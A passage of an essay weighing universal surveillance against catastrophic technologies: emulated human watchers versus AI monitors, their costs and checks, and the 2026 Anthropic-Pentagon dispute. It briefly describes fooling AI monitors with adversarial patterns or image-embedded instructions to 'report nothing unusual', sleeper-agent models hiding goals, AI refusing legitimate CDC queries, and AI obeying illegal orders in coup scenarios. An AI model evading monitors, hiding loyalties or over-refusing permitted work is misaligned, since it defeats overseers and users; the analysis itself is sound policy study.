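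Bostrom pairs preventive policing with strong global governance, which would move the world toward the condition Caplan fears most. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for a world government. Bostrom argued in correspondence with him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian later, with no free country outside to serve as a safety valve.

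### What surveillance does to the people under it

The best-known measurement of the long-term harm from surveillance comes from East Germany, where the Stasi had more informers per inhabitant in some regions than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) uses this variation to estimate the harm. Because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that were already discontented or poor, the paper compares places on either side of administrative borders, where living conditions were similar but the density of informers changed. It also uses features of the Stasi's own administration to isolate differences that did not depend on the local population.

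Where the Stasi had used more informers per person, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. Lichter and colleagues describe these economic effects as substantial and long-lasting.

Emulated watchers might do a different kind of damage than human informers. Many Stasi informers were colleagues, neighbors or friends, so people learned to distrust those around them. A resident who knows that a program is watching has no new reason to suspect his neighbor, but he might trust the state even less, and he could not hope to be overlooked.

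People also censor themselves when they learn of surveillance that hasn't harmed them. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, examined visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much online activity American agencies were monitoring. Visits dropped abruptly. Less terrorism news could explain some of the drop, and page visits don't measure whether people also spoke less. Still, the drop suggests that surveillance can deter people from something as mild as looking up an encyclopedia article.

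Research on China is more directly about protest. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues found that local police there bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that unrest then declined where they had bought more. The Innovator quotes Beraja on how fragile autocracies can use AI monitoring to deter civil disobedience before it begins. It is easier to establish that unrest led to purchases than that purchases reduced unrest, since protests often die down without cameras. The cameras also recognize faces but don't understand conversations, so they are a weak stand-in for one-to-one watching.

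In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Schneier and Penney argue that the greatest loss would be the things a society never gets to try. They imagine software that notices every offense, down to littering and jaywalking, and fines the offender at once. They give an early example from Beijing, where a camera system recognized a man named Lao Duan, whom the authorities had blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. A large electronic billboard at an intersection displayed his face, name and citizen number and labeled him untrustworthy.

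Schneier and Penney argue that if enforcement had been perfect from the beginning, moral opinion about same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana could not have changed as it did. Both were at first illegal and widely thought immoral. Later many people came to think them acceptable while they were still illegal, and then the law changed. In Schneier and Penney's account, this could happen only because some people broke the law for decades without getting caught and showed everyone else that no harm came of it.

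The argument is not backed by measurements and proves less than it may seem to. Some reforms have come from people who broke the law openly and went to jail for it, and others from comparison with countries whose laws were different. But many of the people who changed opinion about homosexuality did so quietly, by being known as gay to friends and family, and a watcher for each person would have made that much more dangerous.

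Bostrom's narrower version of preventive policing would let the police suppress only what over 99 percent of people strongly oppose. That rule would have protected same-sex relationships even in the 1950s, because more than 1 percent of people wanted them. But if a government asked people what they opposed while watchers listened to every conversation, many would give the safe answer, and an act could appear to have over 99 percent against it when the true figure was much lower.

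### The forgetting inspector

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could inspect private computers without exposing the owner's secrets. It would have full access, report whether criminal activity was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. A human searching a house for explosives would also see unpaid bills and medication, and could not choose to forget them. Bostrom and Shulman credit the idea to Shulman's 2010 paper and to Hanson's *The Age of Em*.

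A forgetting inspector could watch a home in the same way. It would see the whole evening, answer one question and then cease to exist. If the question was whether the resident was making a bomb, the answer would nearly always be no, and the authorities would learn almost nothing else.

Erasing the inspector after its work leaves gaps even when everyone behaves well. Slow plots are still hard to catch, because erasure destroys the records a later copy would need to connect the clues. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that a mind able to build a detailed model of someone's inner thoughts from public behavior might violate privacy merely by thinking, which erasing it afterward would not undo. A dishonest operator could also secretly save a copy of the inspector before deleting it. Deletion is hard to prove, because an outsider who sees one copy erased can't tell whether another exists.

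The larger problem is that a government can change what the inspectors look for. Suppose a country adopts forgetting inspectors with a list of one offense, making bombs, and some years later a new government adds attending a banned meeting. The inspectors still forget the pills and the toothbrush, and the police still learn only whether each resident has committed a listed offense, but people now go to jail for attending banned meetings.

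A longer list also weakens the privacy that the inspectors' forgetting was supposed to provide. If inspectors check hourly for 20 things, such as meetings, forbidden books, prayers and contact with foreigners, they produce about 175,000 yes-or-no answers about each person every year. Although the inspectors remember nothing, those answers together make a detailed file that would be useful to a secret police force like the Stasi.

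Forgetting does give the meeting's members one advantage. If the government had stored recordings, it could find everyone who had met in the years before the ban. Inspectors that truly forget can report only what happens after the list changes, so people who hear about the change in time can stop meeting or leave the country. But forgetting hurts members who are put on trial, because the only witness no longer exists, and with no recording the defense cannot show that the meeting was a birthday party.

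### Publishing the inspector

Bostrom and Shulman propose that the inspector's source code might be open, so that all parties could verify how it works. That is a good safeguard for an ordinary program, but an emulation is harder to verify. The program that runs the simulated neurons might be short enough for experts to read, but the inspector's character would lie in perhaps 10^15 connections that nobody knows how to interpret. Publishing those connections would also expose the copied person's mind and let plotters practice deceiving the inspector.

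The operator could instead publish a fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file by a standard calculation, which changes if anyone alters the file. Independent examiners would test the template once, in private, and announce its fingerprint. Anyone allowed into the data center could then check that the watchers running there were copies of the approved mind, without reading it.

The fingerprint would not show that banned meetings had been added to the watchers' list, because the template would be unchanged. The operator would give each copy the longer list at the start of its hour. The instructions have to be published too. Even then, publication would only make the change visible, and a government that passes a law against meetings has no reason to hide that.

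A subtler government could leave the list alone and change what the watchers believe. It might tell each new copy that members of a certain reading group are preparing a bomb. A decent watcher would then report their meetings in good faith. It would have little chance of discovering the lie, because it has under an hour to live, no access to newspapers and no memory of hearing the same story about another group last week. So the examiners would also need to check whether the briefings were true, and the government could declare many of the facts in them secret.

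The examiners might also miss something planted in the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. If the two sides build the bot together, the more sophisticated side might hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. They suggest letting the less sophisticated side design the bot and the more sophisticated side inspect it. This fails only if the less sophisticated side cannot build a good enough bot. For emulated watchers, citizens' groups might choose the volunteer to be scanned, and the government would test her. The groups would not have to write software, because they would be judging a person's character.

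Shulman describes a stronger arrangement, intended for rival states. Each state contributes copies from its own trusted lineage to a joint monitoring team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all members can inspect the same feeds. Each member has its own means of alerting the world to a violation, but its messages must be public, and short so that nobody can hide a code in them. Regular resets keep the monitors from carrying military secrets home.

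Within one country, the members could come from the government, the courts and the opposition. If the government added banned meetings to the list, the opposition's copies would see the change within the hour and announce it. This would take about three times the computing. A more basic problem is that an opposition party, unlike Shulman's states, has no army and cannot expel the monitors if the other side cheats. The opposition's copies would report the government's first step toward banning the party, but the arrangement would probably not survive the ban itself.

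### Structured transparency

The engineer Eric Drexler treats the problem as one of controlling who learns what, through which channel and with whose permission. In *Security without Dystopia*, he lists tools for what he calls structured transparency, which lets an overseer learn only specified facts. Designers can strip names from data, limit how many questions investigators may ask, block some kinds of question, and open records only for a set period. They can also require several parties to approve sensitive steps.

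Drexler combines these in a sketch of a system for detecting hijackings, bombs and biological attacks. AI systems inside a secure boundary analyze detailed data and follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat. Investigators outside may ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. They can learn more if there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, much as they could with a court subpoena. Emulated watchers could replace the AI systems inside the boundary.

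The tools protect people at the banned meetings unevenly. A time limit on records protects them as well as forgetting does, because the police cannot look up last year's meetings. A filter on questions blocks questions about the new offense only until someone rewrites the filter.

Limits on the number of questions can block mass surveillance, as Drexler writes, but they are less help against repression, which does not need mass arrests. In a country of 80 million people whose watchers wrongly report one innocent person in a thousand each year, investigators looking only for bombs would have to follow up 80,000 false reports a year. A limit high enough to allow that would leave ample room to pursue the few thousand dissidents whose jailing, on Caplan's account, can keep a nation in fear.

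Splitting permissions among several bodies protects better. Suppose that changing the list requires the consent of five bodies, and that each would give in to the government half of the time. If they decide independently, all five give in about 3 percent of the time. If the same party appointed all five, or if all five were copies of one template, they would tend to give in together, and the chance would rise toward 50 percent.

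Bostrom's panel of 100 randomly chosen citizens has a similar weakness, because he set its threshold at only ten votes to avoid missing bombs. If a fifth of the population supported the ban on meetings, there would be a 99.8 percent chance that at least ten members voted to report one. Requiring 60 votes would protect the meeting but would also let a bomb through whenever most people failed to recognize it. A country could reasonably set a low threshold for deciding that something is dangerous and a much higher one for deciding what belongs on the list.

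Drexler's most encouraging examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limited flights over each other's military sites, inspections of missile facilities, and satellite views into missile silos. Each side revealed some facts and kept others secret. But either side could also end the arrangement, which a citizen who objects to a watcher cannot do. Drexler acknowledges that larger systems bring harder problems of complexity, reliability and trust, and suggests openness about a system's design and operation as one way to build trust.

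### Watchers committed to a constitution

All the safeguards so far assume the watcher will report whatever is on the list. Shulman observes that copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, which suggests choosing watchers who would refuse some orders. The operator would choose a template who believes in free assembly and would never report a peaceful meeting. If the government added such meetings to the list, every copy would refuse at about the same time. Unlike a court or an auditor, the watchers would already be present in every home, and the government could not run the system without them.

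This is probably the best protection against a changed list, but it shifts the struggle to who chooses the template. A government that controls the saved state can replace the believer in free assembly with someone more compliant, and the new copies will be working before the public notices. A government that does not control it can still give the old copies false briefings. It might also change the constitution legally. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Otherwise a ruling party could create the majority it needs.

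If the designers close all these gaps, so that no government can replace, mislead or outvote the watchers, then nobody can correct the watchers either. If a country had installed incorruptible guardians of its constitution in 1950, they would probably have been copied from a respectable volunteer who thought homosexuality was rightly a crime, and they would have defended the liberties that people thought worth defending that year. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly choices that could remove the will to reverse them.

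A compromise would let the country replace the template slowly and in public. The law might allow one replacement every ten years, after an election, and leave copies of the old template free to say what they thought of the new one. A government elected because voters were afraid would then have to face them again before it could change the watchers, though it could use those ten years to change other laws and institutions.

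### Checking the list, the code and the reports

The list of offenses is the easiest part to check because it can be short and public, so any citizen could see if meetings were added. Its wording should leave little to judgment, since an entry such as "preparing violence" would let the government treat meetings as offenses without changing the text. A legislature could require a very large majority to add an offense and only a small minority to remove one. That would slow the response to a newly discovered weapon, which might need an entry within days, so urgent additions could take effect without the large majority but expire after a month unless it confirmed them.

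Checking the code requires checking the machines that run it, so engineers from several institutions, and preferably several countries, would need access to the data centers and the right to publish what they found. They would compare fingerprints, read the briefings and look for hidden copies. Few people have the skill to do this, and the operator would be the obvious employer for most of them.

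The reports are the hardest part to check, because the inspector has forgotten what it saw and an honest system keeps its alarms confidential until police act. Auditors could test the system from outside by staging banned meetings as decoys and seeing whether the police responded. If the system secretly reported one banned meeting in a hundred, about 300 decoys would give a 95 percent chance of at least one police visit. Auditors could also assemble fake bombs to check that the inspectors still reported bomb-making. Courts could help by refusing to hear any case in which the police could not show which listed offense the inspector had reported.

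These auditors, engineers and judges would be watched too. A judge who knows that the government's inspector listens to her conversations will find it harder to rule against the government. But exempting judges would carry the same risk as exempting ministers or soldiers. If that risk is too high, the judges could choose the template for their own watchers. Those watchers would still look for bombs, but the government would not have selected them and could not brief them.

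## Emulated watchers compared with automated AI surveillance

Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one. AI models that are not brain emulations can already describe photographs, transcribe speech and search records for very little money. The argument for emulated watchers assumes that trustworthy attention is scarce and that emulations would supply it better than anything else could. Both assumptions fail if these models can watch people well enough.

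### The price of an AI watcher

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having AI look through every security camera in the United States. He counted 100 million cameras and assumed that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds. AI models process images as tokens, the small units of data by which providers charge. At 1,000 tokens a frame and 10 cents per million tokens, his price for a fairly good open model, the total is about $30 billion a year.

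On the same figures, using the model to watch one person through one camera costs about $315 a year, or 3.6 cents an hour, because a year contains about 3.16 million ten-second intervals. The annual cost is a little over twice Bostrom's illustrative $140. An emulated watcher at $2,740 an hour would cost about 76,000 times as much as the model.

Patel's price is already out of date. He expects a given level of AI ability to get ten times cheaper every year, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At either rate, the $315 would have dropped below $140 around July 2026 and would be about $50 in December. These figures are extrapolated from a trend and may be too low, because the rent for AI chips has been rising.

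The estimate covers only the cost of reading images. Cameras, networks, storage and police cost extra. Most existing cameras point at shops, streets and parking lots, but a plotter works in a kitchen or a garage. Watching him would take something like Bostrom's freedom tag.

One still frame every ten seconds also misses a lot. Passing somebody an envelope takes perhaps three seconds, so the chance that a frame catches it is only about 30 percent. A still can show a man bent over a lamp with a screwdriver, but not whether he is putting something in or taking something out, and it has no sound. Reading one frame a second costs ten times as much, and reading ordinary video at 30 frames a second costs 300 times as much. The table compares these costs with the cost of an emulation, using Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly decline for the models and the 1.49-fold trend in chip prices for the emulation.

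| Watcher for one person | Cost per year at 2026 prices | When it falls below $140 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model, one frame every ten seconds | $315 | mid-2026 |
| AI model, one frame a second | $3,150 | 2027 |
| AI model, 30 frames a second | $95,000 | late 2028 |
| Emulation with simple neurons | $24 million | 2057 |

The cost of AI surveillance falls much faster than the cost of emulation because developers keep finding smaller models that do the same job, which saves money even when chips don't get cheaper. An emulation has to reproduce one particular brain, so most of its savings would have to come from the hardware. The 13-fold yearly decline in AI costs can't last forever, but even if it slowed in December 2026 to the pace of chips alone, a model processing full video would still come within the budget around 2038, almost two decades before the emulation. The figures for video are probably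 too high, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a model doesn't need to process all of each one. An operator could also raise the frame rate only when the model flagged something, though a careful plotter would try to avoid being flagged.

### Which is likely to arrive first

Forecasts for human brain emulation range from a few decades to some time this century. Automated surveillance doesn't need a breakthrough of that kind. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers at once, if AI by then needs about as much computation as the brain does for the same work. An emulation would probably need far more computation, because it has to reproduce the brain's machinery as well as its results.

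The first emulated watcher would therefore probably enter a world where governments had used AI monitors for decades. A government that discovered a black ball in the 2030s would use the AI monitors it already had. Better AI might make emulation possible sooner, for instance by tracing neurons faster, but it would also improve the AI monitors.

The order could reverse if governments stopped the development of advanced AI because they thought it too dangerous, while neuroscience continued. Emulated watchers make the most sense in that world. They might help enforce the ban, as Shulman imagined copies policing dangerous technologies. But governments would have to maintain the ban for decades before the watchers existed.

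### Memory, context and false alarms

A retired detective knows a great deal about how people behave when they are frightened, grieving or hiding something, while a current AI model has learned about people mostly from text and images. The model has also learned more chemistry and more languages than she has, so an operator would not need a second template, trained as a biologist, to watch laboratories.

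AI models are better suited than emulated watchers to detecting slow plots. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually innocuous data into a full picture of anybody's life. He was describing a danger to liberty, but the same ability would connect the plotter's rented garage with his laboratory glassware and the dog he gave away.

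If a model wrote 100 words of notes about each hour, three months of notes would come to roughly 280,000 tokens. At Patel's price, a second model could reread all of them every day for about $10 a year. Having a fresh copy of the detective review the same records for two hours would cost about $5,500 a day. The notes have the same weakness as they do for emulations, because the model writing them might leave out the dog.

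Models can also misjudge who is using them. Judge Rita Lin describes a small example in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one Anthropic tailored for government, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A disease expert and a poisoner may type the same question, and a model that receives only the text has to treat them alike. A watcher that could also see the person's laboratory and working week would have more evidence for telling them apart.

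Surveillance on this scale requires a very low false alarm rate. A model that judges one frame every ten seconds makes 3.16 million judgments about each person a year. If it may wrongly report only one innocent person in 10,000 a year, the most that Bostrom's frightened public would accept, it can raise no more than one false alarm in about 32 billion frames. No practical system would raise an alarm over a single frame. It would wait for several consistent signs, as a person would, and so would need the cheap long memory described above.

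A model has some advantages over a human watcher. It gives the millionth frame the same computation as the first, so its detection doesn't decline as the radar operators' did in their first 30 minutes. Whoever runs the model can also fix its alarm threshold, so the rarity of plotters need not make it less likely to flag one. Lowering the threshold still produces more false alarms, as it does with a person.

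Testing an AI is also far cheaper. A million hour-long staged tests would cost about $36,000 at Patel's price, compared with $2.7 billion for an emulation. The tests would still cover only the plots that the testers thought of. Nobody has recordings of thousands of real plotters preparing a Type-1 attack, so nobody can show in advance that either kind of watcher would catch them.

### Fooling a model and fooling a detective

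Some tricks that would not fool a person can fool AI models. Researchers have printed patterns on clothing that hide the wearer from some person-detecting software. A model that reads text in an image may also follow instructions written there, so a plotter could try posting a notice that tells it to report nothing unusual.

If the government ran an openly available model, as in Patel's estimate, a plotter could download the same model and rehearse in private until a disguise worked. He could not do that with the detective unless he stole a copy of her. He could practice on her live, since her hourly resets erase her memory of his failed attempts, but each attempt risks an alarm. A government could keep its AI model secret too, but it would lose outside scrutiny.

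The detective has her own weaknesses, such as pity and boredom. An AI model may also give in to someone who is persistent and plausible. The two would probably fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both.

### The case for a human mind

The best argument for emulations concerns motives. Nobody has a fully reliable solution to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. Developers can train a model and test its behavior, but they cannot directly inspect the aims that training produced. Judge Lin's order treats it as undisputed that models like Claude can diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

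The detective's motives come from a childhood, a career and friendships. Her former colleagues can describe how she behaved when nobody was checking. People have long experience of how humans go wrong, and know to look for resentment, debts, vanity and divided loyalties. If the emulation is faithful, all of this applies to every copy of her, and her operator doesn't need a theory of alignment to run them.

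An emulation would also be harder to tamper with. Forethought worries about secret loyalties, where an AI's builders train it to serve them while it appears to serve the law. Researchers have already built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that hide their real goals until they can act on them. If Hanson is right that brains will long remain too poorly understood to allow more than limited tweaks, nobody could easily give an emulated detective a hidden loyalty.

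But somebody could recruit the detective before her scan. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Ames worked in one agency, whereas copies of a detective with a hidden allegiance would be watching every home. Early emulations will probably also contain errors, and an interview might not reveal an error that affected her sympathy for strangers. Her examiners would then face something close to the alignment problem, though her mind would seem reassuringly familiar.

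Operators can copy and reset AI models as easily as emulations. In the court case, the government worried that Claude could "drift" as its maker introduced new data. Judge Lin found it undisputed that a deployed model is static and that its maker cannot alter it or shut it down remotely. An emulation, by contrast, needs the reset because its connections must change for it to form memories. A model's behavior still depends on what it has just read, so three months of notes about a likeable man might sway it much as three months of acquaintance would sway the detective. But it would be easier to start again with a clean copy of the model and get a second opinion.

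An operator can record every step of an AI model's computation, and could do the same for an emulation, but both records would be mostly numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Models are easier to study because they are smaller, run on ordinary hardware and exist today. Researchers can already interpret some of what happens inside them.

Using AI models is probably much better morally than using emulations. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that faithful emulations would be conscious, every reset deletes a being that very likely matters morally. Whether any current AI model has experiences is much less clear. But a model that understood grief, humor and deceit as well as the detective does might give people similar reasons for concern, and Bradley and Saad would demand a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that the model had experiences.

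### Models that screen and emulations that review

A government could use both kinds of watcher, with models watching everybody and emulations examining what the models flag. This would be the High-tech Panopticon with emulations in place of the freedom officers.

If screening costs $50 per person per year, $90 of Bostrom's $140 remains for review. Over eight billion people that is $720 billion, which buys about 260 million emulated hours at today's $2,740 an hour. If each case takes an hour to review, the models could flag one person in 30 every year. That is enough for the operator to set a low threshold, so a plot would have to look only slightly odd to reach a reviewer.

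The reviewers would remove false alarms, but they could not find plots that the models had missed. If the models flag 90 percent of the plotters and the reviewers recognize 90 percent of those, the system catches 81 percent, a smaller share than either stage alone, and about 1,500 of 8,000 get through. The reviewers would also see only one plotter in about 37,000 cases, so they would tend to miss rare targets, as humans do, although the models could mark what seemed odd in each case.

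Human reviewers would do the same job for much less. At $50,000 a year each, $720 billion would employ about 14 million officers, who would work more than a hundred times as many hours as the emulations. Until an emulated hour costs no more than a human one, emulations would make sense only for cases that nobody wants a human to see, such as footage of somebody's bedroom or the working recipe for a weapon. An emulated inspector could judge such a case and then forget what it saw.

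Human review also helps only if people act on the reviewer's decision. In October 2025, software that scans school cameras for guns raised an alarm about a 16-year-old holding a bag of Doritos outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The district's safety staff looked at the image and canceled the alert, but the principal missed the cancellation, and police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed him. An emulated reviewer would not have helped the boy, because the staff had already judged the image correctly and the mistake came afterward.

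Emulations might be more useful as auditors. A few hundred copies of trusted people could examine the models for secret loyalties, stage plots to test them and compare their alarms with the official list of offenses. The models could check the emulations' reports for signs of drift. Anyone trying to corrupt the system would then have to corrupt two very different kinds of mind. A thousand auditors running continuously would cost $24 billion a year at today's prices, a small part of the budget.

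### A supplier that refused

The Stasi needed tens of thousands of people willing to watch their neighbors, while a government that watches with AI models needs a willing supplier or a model it can run without one. In 2026 an American supplier refused, and the dispute is the best evidence so far of how much such a refusal can achieve.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

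In his statement of February 26, 2026, Amodei accepts that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic also raised a practical worry with the Department, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

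The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that doing so would be illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Department objected to a supplier having any say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. Patel sides with Anthropic because he objects to punishing the company, but he writes that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down the contract himself, since an army cannot rely on software that a company might withdraw.

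Both sides could say they opposed illegal surveillance, so the argument depended on how much the law allows. Amodei points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Patel adds that the Fourth Amendment does not protect data that people share with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. He also recalls that the National Security Agency once used a law allowing it to collect "relevant" records to justify collecting practically every phone record in the country. A model bound only by the law could therefore conduct a great deal of surveillance.

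Anthropic refused the new terms, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down one designation. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

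Without waiting for the courts, the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude by June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 percent of the Department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest was due to follow by October.

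A supplier can decline to take part in surveillance, but it cannot stop it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limit on surveillance existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing the limit and could not see directly how the Department used Claude. It could refuse in advance, and says that doing so has cost it billions of dollars in business. Patel expects that by 2028 open models will be good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and after that a government would not need to ask any company.

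The appeals court's reasoning also bears on watchers who would refuse unconstitutional orders. The law lets the government exclude a product if somebody might manipulate it so that it fails to work. The majority had no doubt that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). If that ruling stands and a template is chosen for its refusal to report peaceful meetings, the US military could treat it as a defective part. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

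Suppliers' employees can refuse too. Clearinghouse records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the same year that the Department tested their employers' models as replacements for Anthropic's. The brief did not stop the replacement, but a company has to take some account of what its skilled staff think while it needs them, and replacing them with AI would remove that need.

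### Staff who never refuse

Forethought bases its warning about coups on the same loss. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fire, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can stall or walk out, which spreads some power through society. A leader with enough capable AI systems loyal only to that leader could do without these people. Strikes would lose their force because AI would do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually replace even those who helped in the coup.

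Forethought thinks this could begin without anybody planning a coup. In one of its scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Under pressure, some of the robots obey an illegal order. In another scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the government with only minimal checks that it obeys the law, and the courts allow it.

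Patel gives two examples of what such a government would lose. In 1989 East German border guards did not shoot the people crossing the Berlin Wall. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and broke protocol by not reporting it to his superiors.

Emulations differ only slightly from trained AI on this point. A ruler who wants emulated staff needs at least one real person to copy, and that person can refuse. A force copied from Petrov might well do what Petrov did, but a ruler would look for an obedient person to copy instead. Finding such a person might be harder than training a compliant model, since people usually have reasons for their loyalty and can stop being loyal when those reasons no longer hold.

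Resetting the copies removes most of that difference. The demonstrators in Leipzig marched for weeks before the night when the police held back, so the officers had time to talk to their families and wonder which side they were on. A copy that lives for an hour doesn't have that time. The resets that keep a good watcher from turning bad therefore also keep a tyrant's watcher from having second thoughts.

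Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The same rule would suit emulations, with courts, parliament and the opposition each choosing a template. But in the Anthropic dispute, having several suppliers made it easier for the Department to drop the one that objected, because the others could take over its work. Suppliers restrain a government only if the law requires it to keep using several at once and gives each the right to see and publicly disclose what the others are doing.

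## Whether the protection is worth the danger

A society with several independent suppliers of watchers, each free to expose the others, would still run some risk of tyranny. The case for accepting that risk depends on the two premises not yet tested: that only universal monitoring would contain a Type-1 vulnerability, and that the protection is worth the danger of repression.

### Why narrower measures are not general solutions

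Bostrom considers keeping dangerous knowledge secret, controlling materials, deterring attackers and taking more care in research. He thinks each would help against only some threats.

Secrecy laws mostly protect military information. Under a 1951 American law, defense agencies can order inventors who apply for a patent to keep the invention secret, but the law does not bind inventors who never apply. Scientists have rarely tried to censor themselves, and when some tried over bird flu research, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results. One dissenter is enough to break an agreement to keep a secret. For example, if 100 researchers know a secret and each has a hypothetical 3 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. Even if all of them kept quiet, someone else could make the same discovery.

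AI may weaken secrecy further. Some developers of AI tools for biology withhold some details of how their tools work, partly to limit misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a British government test of whether agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this. If they do, withholding details would prevent misuse for less time.

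Controls on materials do not help against a weapon made of glass and metal, and deterrence does not stop people who are willing to die. A careful laboratory can prevent its own accidents, but its care does not stop a stranger who wants to kill, and careless laboratories may take up the same research. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure, and the assessment itself may spread dangerous knowledge. Stopping all invention everywhere would work, but Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe.

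He concludes that a "general" ability to contain such technologies requires universal monitoring, because nobody knows which black ball will come out of the urn. The argument for emulated watchers needs more than this, because if narrower measures could handle the most likely black balls, universal monitoring would add protection only against the rest.

### How many people would do it

Hardly anybody wants to destroy civilization. Most terrorists want something that mass death would spoil, such as territory or a change of government, and a state can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and probably less well organized. Some very destructive acts already look feasible yet almost never happen, so either the acts are harder than they look, the people drawn to them are less competent than expected, or the police are better at stopping them than expected.

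Bostrom replies by pointing to two groups that had the will and some resources. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. The historical record also covers only a period when such weapons were hard to make.

The objection is stronger for weapons that are difficult to use. If anybody can use the weapon and one person in a million wants to, there are 8,000 potential attackers. If using it takes a skill that one person in a thousand has, and skill and motive are unrelated, there are eight. If the motive is also a hundred times rarer than Bostrom supposes, the expected number at any time is 0.08, and the chance that at least one appears in a century is about 21 percent. The small number of would-be attackers is therefore good protection against a weapon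 for as long as it is difficult to use.

The number of would-be attackers may also depend on how governments behave. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creates more of the people it is meant to stop.

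A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no measurements. By Bostrom's reasoning, halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 percent of the risk, so doubling it should add only about as much. But if the residual doubled, a force that stops 99 percent of plotters would let 160 through instead of 80.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković also objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look random. He proposes that researchers map the possible technologies in advance, mark the dangerous ones and avoid them. He compares this to taking a broken-down car to a mechanic who knows which parts tend to fail, rather than replacing every part or having the manufacturer monitor them all. Forecasters already have some of the tools, such as expert surveys and patent analysis, though Ćirković admits that a critic may think the whole map too complex to draw.

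Bostrom's own principle of differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, needs at least a rough map of this kind. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it could make bombs easier to build while lowering the price of nuclear energy only slightly. Even a month's delay might matter if a technology adds to the risk every month until a defense is ready.

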